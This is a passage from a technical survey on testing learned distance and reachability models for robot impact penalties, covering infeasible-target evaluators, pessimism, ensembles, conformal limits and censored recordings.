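A quasimetric network is misspecified if its built-in structure does not match the quantity it is learning. Myers and colleagues write in their paper on TMD that earlier quasimetric methods fail in random environments or when the recordings show poor behaviour. The shortest discounted distance is a quasimetric even in a random environment, so the structure suits that target. Problems arise when the data or the loss train the network towards a different target.

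Behaviour distance can break the triangle inequality because recordings usually mix journeys towards different goals. An agent might go straight from A to B when it wants B, and straight from B to C when it wants C, but wander when it heads from A to C. A quasimetric network then has to distort some of the recorded distances to satisfy the inequality. If it shortens the distance from A to C, it usefully stitches the two direct journeys together. If it lengthens the other two distances, its estimates for those recorded journeys become less accurate.

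Luck causes a more dangerous error. Bao and colleagues point out that some value-learning methods treat a trajectory that succeeded through a lucky teleport as if the agent could repeat it, which they call optimistic bias. QRL has the same bias because it limits the distance across every recorded transition to at most 1. The triangle inequality spreads the error, because one lucky transition shortens every route that passes through it. If a single recording shows a dropped vase landing unbroken on a cushion, the learned distances may make dropping a vase look like a safe way to put it down. Every state with an intact vase then looks easy to reach from the moment the robot lets go, and the penalty for letting go almost disappears.

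## Checking distance estimates for states the agent has never reached

The distance model has no direct evidence about a state the agent has never reached, but it still outputs a distance. Suppose a house has a storeroom that the robot has never entered, and the model estimates that it is 15 steps away. That estimate may reflect what the model learned about other rooms, or it may be arbitrary, and the builder can't tell which from the number alone.

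### Unvisited, blocked and impossible states

An unvisited state is one the robot could reach but never has, such as standing in the storeroom. An impossible state, such as the robot standing inside a wall, does not exist in the environment. A blocked state exists, but the robot can't reach it from its current state. Once the robot has smashed the blue vase, every state in which that vase is whole is blocked, even if such states appear in thousands of recordings.

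*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) draws these distinctions for agents that plan with a generator, a model that proposes states to aim for. Blocked and impossible states are both infeasible targets, but a builder can recognise only the impossible ones from the state alone, because whether a state is blocked also depends on where the robot starts.

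Zhao and colleagues call a target feasible within τ steps if the agent's policy has any chance of reaching it in that time, so a storeroom 20 steps away is infeasible within 16 steps and feasible within 30. A target can also stand for a set of states, such as all those in which the blue vase is whole, wherever the robot is. They prove that a set is infeasible only if every state in it is infeasible. Sets suit an impact penalty well because the vase's owner doesn't care where the robot is.

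Distance estimates used in a penalty most need to be accurate for blocked states, because irreversible damage turns reachable states into blocked ones. If the estimates wrongly treat a blocked state as reachable, the penalty for the damage is too small, whereas the same mistake in a planner makes the robot follow a plan that can't work.

### What recorded journeys leave out

Many training methods pair a state with a later state from the same trajectory. The later state was reachable because the recorded agent got there from the earlier one. These pairs therefore never include an unreachable goal, however many a builder collects.

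For example, if distances are learned by regression on elapsed steps from recordings of 200 steps, the estimated distance from a broken vase back to a whole one never exceeds 200. A distance of 200 corresponds to a reachability of 0.13 at γ = 0.99, when the true value is 0.

Pairing each state with any other state in its episode, earlier or later, helps a little. If the robot breaks the vase at step 50, the builder can pair the state at step 60 with the state at step 40 as a blocked goal. But this misses impossible states, goals that were already blocked when the episode began and, if episodes are short, distant goals. Zhao and colleagues argue that collecting more data of the same kind won't correct these errors.

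Some methods, including temporal-difference learning, can draw goals from all the recordings. This gives them many more blocked goals, but still no impossible ones and no room that is missing from every recording.

### An evaluator trained on infeasible targets

Zhao and colleagues add a separate network, which they call an evaluator, to an existing planning agent. It trains on the agent's transitions and the generator's proposals, and the builder doesn't have to change either the agent or the generator. For a state s, an action a and a target g, the evaluator outputs a probability for each possible number of steps to the target. Its update rule is

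D(s,a,g) ← 1 + D(s′,a′,g),

where D is the random number of steps, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent's policy picks there. If s′ satisfies the target, the remaining distance is 0. If the episode ends at s′ without reaching the target, the remaining distance is infinite.

Suppose the vase is broken, the target is a whole vase, and the untrained evaluator estimates that the target is 3 steps away from every state. No transition reaches the target, so no update contains a 0. The first round of updates raises the estimates to 4, the next to 5, and so on until all the probability is in the last bin. Nobody has to label the target as infeasible, as long as it appears in the training pairs.

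The binned output resembles the one that Eysenbach and colleagues used in 2019. The main difference is in the choice of training pairs. The default mixture has three sources:

| Share of pairs | Source of the target | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The same episode | Short journeys between nearby states |
| 25% | Other episodes of the same task | Long journeys and blocked states |
| 25% | The generator | Impossible states, and blocked ones that the generator proposes |

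The program produces this mixture by replacing the target with a generated one a quarter of the time. Otherwise, it takes the target from the same episode for two thirds of the pairs and from other episodes for the rest. Zhao and colleagues keep half the pairs within one episode because nearby reachable targets matter most to a planner. If the amount of training is fixed, each infeasible pair replaces an ordinary one.

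The builder can add up the first τ bins to get the chance of arriving within τ steps. The builder can also multiply each bin's probability by γ^t, where t is the bin's number of steps, and add the results to get the reachability of the target under the agent's current policy. An impact penalty could use this reachability value, but it reflects only the agent's present skill, and the last bin again mixes long distances with infinite ones.

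The evaluators in the experiments had 16 bins. With γ = 0.99, giving the last bin a weight of γ^16 results in a reachability of 0.85 for an impossible target, while giving it a weight of 0 makes a room 20 steps away count as unreachable. This hardly matters for a planner that chooses nearby subgoals, but an evaluator used for a penalty would need about 460 bins before the weight of the last one fell to 0.01.

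### The sword-and-shield world

Measuring errors on infeasible targets requires knowing which targets are infeasible. Zhao and colleagues built a grid world small enough to calculate this exactly. The agent must find a sword and a shield and then reach a monster. Touching lava, or meeting the monster without both items, ends the episode.

The agent can't drop an item once it has picked it up, so after taking the sword it can no longer reach any state in which it has no sword, just as it can't reach any state with an intact vase after breaking that vase. With two items, the world has the same structure as a room with two vases that the robot can break but not mend.

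The world also shows why the evaluator needs targets from other episodes. If the agent takes the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, the state "shield but no sword" occurs only in the second. The program pairs a sword-first state with this target to give the evaluator an example of a goal that can occur in the world but can't be reached from the current state.

The researchers ran the main experiment with 20 random seeds. Each run used 50 training layouts of 12 by 12 cells and 1.5 million steps of experience. They then tested the agent on 80 new layouts, some with less lava than in training and some with more. The agent started each test far from the monster, with neither item.

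About 3 per cent of the generator's targets were impossible and about 5 per cent were blocked. Some showed the agent surrounded by lava, and others required an agent holding both items to reach a state in which it held neither. The researchers trained the generator only on later states from the same episode, because generators trained on the other kinds of pair proposed blocked states more often. A builder should therefore train the evaluator on those other kinds of pair, even though they make the generator worse.

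These small percentages can still do a lot of harm. LEAP, one of the tested agents, plans a chain of up to three subgoals. If each subgoal had an 8 per cent chance of being infeasible, 22 per cent of three-subgoal chains would contain at least one infeasible subgoal. LEAP also searches for the shortest chain rather than picking subgoals at random, so it tends to favour infeasible subgoals that look like shortcuts. It failed so often on the 12-by-12 grids that the researchers moved its tests to 8-by-8 grids.

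The other main agent, Skipper, links candidate states into a map and plans a route through it. Adding the evaluator reduced Skipper's distance errors for impossible and blocked targets. The evaluator also improved its estimates for distant reachable states, which the researchers credit to the pairs from other episodes. Skipper then chose infeasible targets less often and did better on the new layouts. LEAP improved in the same ways. The researchers plot these results with 95 per cent confidence intervals but don't state percentage reductions, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

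The best mixture depended on the agent and the world. In the sword-and-shield world, Skipper did best on new layouts when half its pairs came from other episodes and none from the generator, while LEAP did best with half from the generator and none from other episodes. In a simpler world where the agent starts with both items, so that no state is blocked, pairs from the generator helped both agents most. For a robot whose main hazard is breaking things, Skipper's result suggests including more pairs from other episodes, but LEAP's result is a reason to test this first.

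The evaluator also helped Dyna, a classic method that uses a model to invent a next state and then updates its values as if the transition had happened. Zhao and colleagues cancelled an update when the evaluator gave less than a 5 per cent chance of reaching the invented state in one step, which improved both Dyna's value estimates and its performance. A builder who trains a distance model on imagined runs could use the same check, because a single invented transition from a broken vase to a whole one would create a false shortcut.

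The evidence is limited for someone building a penalty because the researchers measured distance errors and task success, not side effects. They also let training episodes start from any non-terminal state, so the training layouts contained few places that the agent could reach but had never seen. The results on new layouts show that the evaluator can apply what it learned to unfamiliar arrangements of familiar things, but not how it would handle a type of room that was missing from its training.

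In a grid, the program can also check for arrival by testing whether two states are identical. With camera images, the builder has to decide how similar two states must be to count as the same. If the test is too loose, it will match an image of a cracked vase to an image of a whole one, and the evaluator will learn that the return distance is 0. Zhao and colleagues wrote a similarity test for DreamerV2, an agent that learns from images, but lacked the computing power to produce results with it.

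### Classifiers for realistic states and reachable goals

*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (Kobanda, Radji and colleagues, 2025) uses a check that needs less computation. Its method, ProQ, places landmarks across a maze and plans routes between them with a learned quasimetric. The landmarks repel one another like electric charges, which spreads them out but can also push them through the walls. A classifier keeps them inside by estimating whether each landmark resembles the recorded states.

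The recordings contain only real states, so the researchers have to make their own negative examples. They take two recorded states, s₁ and s₂, and either blend them or extend the line beyond one of them:

blended state = (1 − α)s₁ + αs₂,

extended state = (1 + β)s₁ − βs₂,

where α and β are random numbers between 0 and 1. They assume that the results are unreachable unless they match recorded states.

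In the largest maze, ProQ reached 92 per cent of its goals after training on long recordings and 99 per cent after training on short ones. QRL did much worse on both. When the researchers removed the classifier, many landmarks drifted outside the maze. Planned routes could then pass through places that don't exist, and the estimated travel times were too short.

The classifier works in a maze, but it could misjudge two of the household robot's three kinds of state. It should correctly reject a robot inside a wall. It would accept a whole blue vase after the breakage, because whole vases appear in the recordings and the classifier doesn't take the robot's current state as an input. It might also reject the storeroom. If the storeroom lies between the kitchen and the hall, blending a kitchen position with a hall position can produce a storeroom position, which the training labels as a negative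 example. The classifier's theoretical guarantee assumes that every real state is close to a recorded one, so it doesn't cover this case.

Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, do take the starting point into account. To train a robot mostly on goals it can reach, they classify combinations of state, action and goal by whether the goal is reachable. The examples known to be reachable pair a state with a later one from the same trajectory. The other examples pair states with random recorded goals, which may or may not be reachable.

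If the researchers labelled every random pair as unreachable, the classifier would learn to reject many reachable goals. They instead assume that half of the random pairs are reachable and correct the loss accordingly:

loss on unreachable pairs = loss on random pairs − 0.5 × loss on known reachable pairs.

All three terms measure the loss from calling a pair unreachable, and the program replaces a negative result with 0. The estimate on the left already includes the share of unreachable pairs, so the program can train on it without a confirmed example of one.

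On six simulated robot tasks, this approach usually improved on standard training. With a common method called TD3BC, the score for rotating a block in a robot hand rose from 32.8 to 49.4 when half the recordings came from an expert. When only a tenth came from an expert, the block-rotation score didn't improve, but the score for pushing an object rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

A penalty needs a stricter test than Yang and Pajarinen's classifier, which favours false positives so that training doesn't miss a reachable goal. Even a goal with a predicted reachability of zero keeps at least 37 per cent of the sampling weight of a goal with a predicted reachability of one. In a penalty, the same leniency about whether the agent can return to a state would hide damage. The classifier also can't correct a wrong distance, because it only converts the learned Q-value, which represents the expected number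 of steps, into a probability. If an impossible repair has the same Q-value as a long one, both get the same score.

### When good test scores hide a missing state

A model can pass its usual tests and still fail on the one state that matters. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a 13-by-13 grid with four rooms. The model compresses each observation into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change after an action. A planner then looks for actions that lead to the goal.

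Each training episode ended when the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded transitions started with the agent on the goal. When the researchers decoded the agent's position from the model's representation of that state, it was off by 10.5 cells, compared with about 0.005 for every other cell. No imagined plan could end at the goal, and the planner's success rate was zero.

The standard metrics didn't reveal the problem. The model predicted next states, longer sequences and positions perfectly, but the test data, like the training data, didn't include the missing state. When the researchers let the agent walk through the goal while collecting data, planning success rose to 100 per cent for both versions of the model and all random seeds, while the standard metrics stayed the same.

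The experiment tested a world model, but a distance model can have the same gap. Suppose the builder stops each recording when the robot breaks something, which is a natural way to collect data safely. A broken vase then appears only at the end of a recording, so the training data includes paths to the damage but none leading away from it. The model's estimate of the return distance would have no data behind it, though its scores on ordinary journeys could still be excellent.

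Adding the missing state to the test set isn't enough if the builder reports only the average error. In a grid with 100 open cells, one error of 10.5 cells and 99 errors of 0.005 cells average about 0.11 cells, which looks harmless even though the planner never succeeds.

### Why a cautious default can make a penalty blind

The simplest way to handle a state the agent has never reached is to give it a fixed reachability until the agent learns more. Krakovna and colleagues used 0 in their 2019 experiments. When the agent moved from s to s′, it updated the reachability of y from x for every x that could reach s and every y that s′ could reach. The reachability of a state the agent had never entered stayed at 0.

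This default is cautious for planning, because the robot won't rely on a place it has never reached. It isn't cautious in relative reachability, where a never-reached state contributes 0 − 0, so the robot can make that state permanently unreachable without any recorded loss.

Suppose the robot is penalized for losing access to any of 140 places in the house, 40 of which are in a storeroom it has never entered. The robot pushes a heavy bookcase across the storeroom door and can't move it back. If delay doesn't count, the true penalty is 40/140, or about 0.29. The learned penalty is 0, because the robot can still reach the 100 places it knows, and its estimated reachability for the other 40 was already 0 before it moved the bookcase.

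An optimistic default doesn't help, because if every never-reached place starts at 1, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. The table shows the results for one storeroom place 15 steps away, with γ = 0.99.

| Reachability before and after sealing | Effect on planning | Loss in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | The robot never plans to go there | 0 |
| 0.0066 and 0.0066 (500 steps) | The robot treats it as very remote | 0 |
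| 1 and 1 | The robot plans as if it were already there | 0 |
| 0.86 and 0 (true values) | The robot goes there only while it can | 0.86 |

The 500-step row is relevant to learned quasimetrics because ProQ, which trains its distances much as QRL does, stops pushing random pairs of states apart at about 500 steps. If the estimated distance is about 500 steps both before and after an action, the two values cancel, just as the zeros do.

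The result is slightly different if the penalty covers full states, including whether the bookcase blocks the door. The robot then receives some penalty because it can't return to the states it visited in which the door was clear. But the penalty doesn't count the loss of the storeroom itself. It even falls as the storeroom gets bigger, because each unvisited state increases the number of states in the average without adding to the loss.

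The 2019 experiments were unlikely to expose this problem. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes in tiny grids, and their share of random moves fell gradually from 100 per cent to zero over the first 9,000. They probably visited nearly every state that mattered. A household robot can't explore that thoroughly, especially if reaching some states would mean breaking vases.

Other measures have related problems, and the same default can hide all the damage under one and penalise a harmless action under another. In a deterministic world, sealing the storeroom doesn't change the future-task bonus from Krakovna and colleagues if a default assigns 0 to both of the reachabilities that the bonus compares, or 1 to both. The unreachability penalty uses only one estimate, the reachability of the baseline state. If the robot has never visited that state, a default of 0 produces the maximum penalty, even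 when the robot could get there in one step.

To register the loss, the model must produce different distance estimates before and after the robot moves the bookcase. A network trained in many simulated houses might learn that a clear doorway usually leads to a reachable room and that a blocked one doesn't. Zhao and colleagues' results on new layouts make this plausible, although their experiments didn't involve sealing a room. A builder could also give each estimate an uncertainty range and use the worse end to calculate the penalty. In either case, the storeroom must be on the list of targets. If the builder samples targets only from the robot's recordings, the storeroom will be missing from the list, and even a perfect distance model won't protect it.

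### Filtering targets without deleting the damage

A builder who has trained an evaluator may want to use it to remove targets from the penalty's list. This is reasonable for impossible states, which would add nothing to the penalty if reachabilities were exact but can add to it because learned values are noisy. Suppose 8 of 100 targets are impossible, and the estimated loss for each is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Relative reachability counts the positive errors and replaces the negative ones with zero, so the average counted loss for each impossible target is 0.1. Averaged over all 100 targets, these losses add 0.008 to the penalty, almost as much as the 0.01 for completely losing access to one real target.

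However, the filter must not remove states that the robot has blocked. If the evaluator checks each target from the robot's current position after the robot has sealed the storeroom, it will correctly find that the storeroom is infeasible. The program will then delete the storeroom from the list, and the penalty will no longer include its loss. A more accurate evaluator would make this deletion more likely.

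The builder can avoid this by checking feasibility from the baseline state. The storeroom was reachable from there, so it stays on the list. A position inside a wall is removed because it is infeasible from both the baseline state and the current state. A planner should check from the current state instead, because its plans depend on where the robot can go now.

### A test procedure

Zhao and colleagues compare estimates with exact distances and report errors separately for each kind of target. This makes their method a good model for testing, and a builder can adapt it to an impact penalty as follows.

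1. Generate many small simulated houses and compute the exact reachability of every state from every other state. Zhao and colleagues calculated distances under the agent's current policy, but a penalty needs them under the best policy.
2. Hold out regions. In some houses, remove every recording that enters a particular room, but leave its door visible from the rooms that remain. In others, remove everything that happens after a breakage, to reproduce the kind of gap that Li and colleagues found.
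3. Add known one-way transitions, such as a vase that breaks or a door that locks for good. Include similar changes that the robot can reverse, such as a vase that tips over without breaking. Otherwise a model could pass by treating every change as permanent.
4. Add impossible targets. Take some from the agent's generator, if it has one, and make others by blending recorded states.
5. Report errors separately for visited, unvisited, blocked and impossible states. For reachable states, divide the results further by true distance, for example 1 to 10 steps, 11 to 50, 51 to 200 and over 200. Test both directions of each journey and record whether each estimate is too high or too low.
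6. Compute the full penalty for a set of harmful and harmless actions, once with exact reachabilities and once with learned ones. Include the sealing of a held-out room.

For targets the agent cannot reach, the builder should report errors in predicted reachability, because the true distance is infinite and an average error in steps would be meaningless. The table lists the mistakes to look for.

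| Kind of state | True reachability from here | Mistake that harms planning | Mistake that harms the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited and reachable | γ^d in a deterministic world | Wrong order of near and far goals | Wrong change in reachability after an action |
| Unvisited but reachable | γ^d in a deterministic world | Too low, so the robot ignores a useful route | The same value before and after the robot cuts off access |
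| Blocked | 0 | Too high, so the robot follows a plan that can't work | Too high, so damage looks reversible |
| Impossible | 0 | Too high, so the robot aims for a state that doesn't exist | Different values before and after a harmless action |

The penalties still need to be compared at the end because the errors in the separate estimates aren't enough to tell whether the difference between them is right. The sealed storeroom is an example of this.

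Pooling the results would hide the most important failures. Suppose 95 per cent of the test pairs are ordinary journeys with an average error of 0.01 in reachability, and the other 5 per cent are blocked returns that the model scores at 0.9 instead of 0. The overall average error is only about 0.05, even though the model rates almost every irreversible change as easy to undo.

The number of one-way transitions in the test also limits what a perfect score can show. If a model detects all of 100 independent one-way transitions, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 transitions with no misses. The transitions should come from houses that the model didn't train on, and the result applies only to the kinds of damage the builder simulated.

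## Setting the level of pessimism

Even a well-tested distance model makes errors, so the builder must decide how the robot should act on uncertain estimates. Pessimism means acting as if the true value were at the more harmful end of the uncertainty range. For a robot planning a journey, that end is the longest plausible distance. An impact penalty subtracts one uncertain reachability from another, so the more harmful end is different for each.

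### Pessimism about a difference

Offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from fixed recordings, has a standard method for pessimism. As *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains, the agent estimates a value and an uncertainty range for each option, then picks the option whose range has the highest lower end. This helps it avoid options that look good only because there is little data on them. The argument below is against copying this method by using the lowest plausible reachability everywhere. It is a new derivation from the definition of relative reachability, not a published result.

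Suppose the target is an intact vase, and the model estimates the target's reachability as 0.8 ± 0.1 from the baseline and 0.7 ± 0.2 from the present state.

| Values used | Baseline | Present | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Lower end of both ranges | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Worst case for the penalty | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The loss is greatest if the vase used to be easy to reach and is now hard to reach. A pessimistic penalty therefore uses the high end of the reachability range for the baseline and the low end for the present state. With γ = 0.99, these correspond to distances of about 10 steps before the action and 69 steps after it.

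Using the lower end of both ranges can make the robot less careful. If the baseline reachability is 0.7 ± 0.3 and the present reachability is 0.6 ± 0.1, the lower ends are 0.4 and 0.5. The penalty is then 0, although the point estimates give 0.1 and the worst case gives 0.5. Lowering both values increases the penalty only when the present reachability is more uncertain than the baseline.

Offline reinforcement learning has a close parallel. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes absolute pessimism, which uses a lower bound on a new policy's value, from relative pessimism, which uses a lower bound on its advantage over the policy that made the recordings. The bound on the advantage is exactly zero when the two policies are the same, so the relative version guarantees a policy no worse than the recorded one at any level of pessimism, while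 the absolute version needs a well-chosen level. In experiments with a related method, *MAHALO* (2023) found that the absolute version was also more sensitive to its settings.

An impact penalty needs to be exactly zero when the robot does nothing in a deterministic world, because its present state is then the stepwise baseline state and no reachability is lost. But if the vase's reachability is 0.8 ± 0.1 and the builder treats the ranges for the baseline and present states as independent, the worst-case loss is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The robot is penalized for doing nothing, because the calculation uses two different values for the same number.

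The problem is worst when nothing is known about a target. Its reachability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the worst-case loss is 1 for every action. In the house with 140 protected places, 40 are in a storeroom that the robot has never entered. The storeroom adds 40/140, or about 0.29, to the penalty for every action, as much as the true penalty for sealing its door. With a penalty weight of 7, this reduces reward by 2 for each ordinary step, so 25 steps cancel out a task reward of 50. If the builder correctly sets the penalty for the no-op to zero, the robot does nothing. If the no-op also has a penalty of 0.29, the storeroom adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the choice, much as when fixed defaults cancelled.

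### Taking the difference within each model

An ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, allows a middle course between point estimates and the worst case. The builder computes the loss within each network m,

Δ_m = max(R_m(s′;x) − R_m(s;x), 0),

and then uses a high quantile of these losses. The table shows this for the intact vase and five networks.

| Network | Baseline | Present | Loss |
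|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

The largest loss within one network is 0.14. Combining the highest baseline value with the lowest present value would give a loss of 0.30, but no network predicts that combination. A network that overestimates every distance lowers both reachabilities, and much of its error therefore cancels. When the robot does nothing, each network compares a state with itself, and the loss is exactly zero.

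This caution also penalises harmless actions. Suppose that, for a harmless action, the networks' differences scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03. Their 90 per cent quantile is then about 0.04, and the robot receives that penalty on every harmless step. The builder can measure this penalty in simulated houses and lower the quantile if the robot stops finishing its tasks.

The result also depends on whether the builder takes the quantile before or after averaging over targets. Suppose there are five targets, and each of five networks predicts a loss of 0.5 on a different target and no loss on the others. Each network's average loss is 0.1, so every quantile of these averages is 0.1. If the builder instead takes the largest predicted loss for each target and then averages, the result is 0.5, which assumes that all five losses happen together. Averaging first suits a long list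 of equally important targets. For an irreplaceable heirloom, the builder should take the quantile for that target alone, because averaging over targets would hide a large loss predicted by only one network.

### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members differ. Eysenbach and colleagues used ensembles to keep false shortcuts out of their maps, and trained every network on the same data with the same loss. They saw little difference between using the largest predicted distance and using the average. The choice could matter more for a penalty, because the largest distance gives the lowest estimate of both reachabilities.

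Work in other fields shows that ensemble members can easily agree on a wrong answer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give a narrow range even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. An ensemble never compares a new input with the training data, so it detects an unfamiliar case only if its members' predictions happen to differ. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks that process graphs converged to very similar predictions despite starting from different random weights. They still agreed when the data shifted and their errors grew. On the shifted data, the ensemble improved on a single network by less than 3 per cent on a standard score for probabilistic predictions.

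Disagreement can also be uninformative. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a simplified ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset. Where the data don't determine the answer, the spread of the predictions depends on the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance without changing how much the networks have learned about the world.

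Learned step distances are especially prone to false agreement. Every network may assign the unvisited storeroom the same default distance before and after the robot seals the door, so every loss and every quantile is zero. Adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't help. The simulated test with sealed rooms can reveal the fault if the builder counts how often the true penalty exceeds the chosen quantile.

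### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply pessimism to whole models of the world. Their idealised agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and updates its belief in each one by Bayes' rule. It takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a share β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models. (This β is a share of belief, unlike the penalty weight β in relative reachability.)

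Suppose the agent gives 90 per cent of its belief to a model in which a shortcut past a vase is worth 0.8, and 7 per cent to a model in which it is worth 0.1. A longer route is worth 0.6 in both. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it considers both and takes the longer route. Each model is a complete account of the world, so the agent never combines the best case from one model with the worst case from another.

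Pessimism discourages exploration, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor chooses the action if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. Both proofs require the true world to be among the agent's models.

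The safety result concerns unprecedented events. For an event E that has never happened, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model μ. The proof imagines a second model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the initial belief in this second model divided by the belief in the true one. While E has not happened, both models predict every observation equally well, so evidence can't change the ratio between them. If β is high enough to include the second model, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or hands over to the mentor.

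The builder doesn't have to describe the event, which is an advantage over a penalty that needs a list of targets. But β may have to be very close to 1. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, keeping the probability below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of mentor-led actions can raise the agent's belief in the true model before it acts alone. If that belief reaches 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough.

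The result covers only unprecedented events. Once the mentor has broken a vase, "a vase breaks" is no longer covered, although "the blue vase breaks" still is. Delayed harm is harder to cover because the theorem concerns actions that make an event happen immediately. To cover leaving the front door open, for example, the event has to be "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to a broken vase", which may be too complex for the agent's class of models to detect.

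In an AI Alignment Forum post about the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) was unsure how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is less likely to outperform the mentor. Rohin Shah commented on the post that an agent with a safe β may end up always deferring. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that requests for help will die out but sets no time limit. The agent is also impossible to compute except with very simple sets of models.

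In Cohen's proposed approximation, an adversary would search for a simple world-model that fits everything observed so far but makes the agent's plan look bad. A builder using learned distances could similarly train one distance model to fit the recordings while making the penalty as large as possible, instead of hoping that an ensemble will disagree in the right place.

### Conformal limits on step distances

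Conformal prediction sets an uncertainty range by measuring errors on fresh cases. The builder sets aside n journeys that the distance model did not train on and, for each, subtracts the predicted number of steps from the actual number. To accept a miss rate of α, the builder sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Adding this error q to a new prediction gives an upper limit:

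upper limit = predicted distance + q.

With 99 journeys and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. If q is 30 steps, a predicted return of 50 steps gets a limit of 80. The true distance will be within the limit at least 95 per cent of the time, however poor the model is. This holds if the new journey and the set-aside ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely.

The 95 per cent figure is an average over all journeys, so, like a pooled test score, it can hide failures on returns after damage. The builder therefore needs to calibrate separately for those returns.

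The assumption behind the guarantee fails for a state the robot has never reached. Every set-aside journey ends somewhere the robot has been, so their errors guarantee nothing about the storeroom. Adding impossible journeys from a simulator can make the upper limit infinite for every journey, even a walk across the kitchen. If 5 of the 99 returns are impossible, their errors are infinite, and the 95th smallest error, which sets the limit, is one of them.

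For an impact penalty, it would be better to calibrate the penalty itself. In simulated houses with known reachabilities, the builder can subtract the learned penalty from the true one for many actions and use the sorted errors in the same way. A single limit then covers the whole difference, and no error can be infinite. The test actions should be ones the robot would choose, because an agent that looks for low penalties tends to pick actions whose penalties the model has underestimated. Errors on random actions will therefore look too small. The guarantee would apply to new houses from the same simulator, but not necessarily to real houses.

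Calibration alone is also a weak requirement. If 80 per cent of attempted returns succeed, a model that always predicts 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, as Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*. It would be useless in a penalty, because the difference between any two predictions would be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 whatever the robot did.

In their own method, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues score a robot's predicted chance of success throughout an episode by the squared difference between that prediction and the final result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. They prove that the policy's own value function is the best predictor under this score, and temporal-difference learning scored better than conventional training on simulated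 and real-robot data. If success means reaching a target before the episode ends, the result is a calibrated estimate of reachability under the policy the robot runs, not under the best policy.

### Attempts cut off before arrival

Many recordings of attempted returns stop too early to show how long the return would take. If a recording stops after 200 steps with the vase still in pieces, the return distance is more than 200 and may be infinite. Statisticians call this right censoring. It also happens in medical studies, which often end while some patients are still alive. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) explains that standard conformal methods don't apply directly to censored data because they need fully observed outcomes.

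A naive solution is to treat the cut-off as the arrival time. *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* (Holmes and Marandon, 2024) shows that this still gives a valid lower limit, since the recorded time is never longer than the true one, but no valid upper limit. Cut-off recordings can therefore supply the shortest plausible distance, which is needed for pessimism about the baseline, but not the longest, which is needed for pessimism about the present state. Dropping the unfinished attempts is worse, because it brings back the bias towards quick repairs that affects regression on elapsed steps.

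Newer methods can also give an upper limit in some cases. Holmes and Marandon give both upper and lower limits for cases similar enough to those with complete outcomes, and only a lower limit for the rest. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) updates the range as time passes, with a guarantee for cases where the event has not yet happened. A robot that had worked on a repair for 100 steps could use this method to revise its estimate of the remaining time.

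Mao (2026), in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data*, uses unfinished records that can still settle a particular question. If the builder asks whether a return takes at most 150 steps, the answer is no for a recording that reaches step 151 without success, even though the true distance is unknown. Mao gives each settled case more weight when fewer records last that long. For instance, if half the recordings continue to step 150, each of those counts twice. In simulations, using partial histories produced narrower ranges with about the same coverage.

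A builder could use this approach to check whether the robot can return within 150 steps, but not whether it can ever return. If every recording stops at step 200, no weighting can reveal what happens at step 300. The 2021 method also assumes that when a recording stops is independent of the outcome, but a person supervising a robot is likely to step in when a repair is going badly.

### Calibrated reachable sets

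Control engineers often ask a simpler question: from which states will a given policy bring a system to its target within a fixed number of steps, without breaking a constraint? *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a learned answer to this question in a simulated race between two drones. The target is a good position ahead of the other drone near a gate, to be reached within 30 steps.

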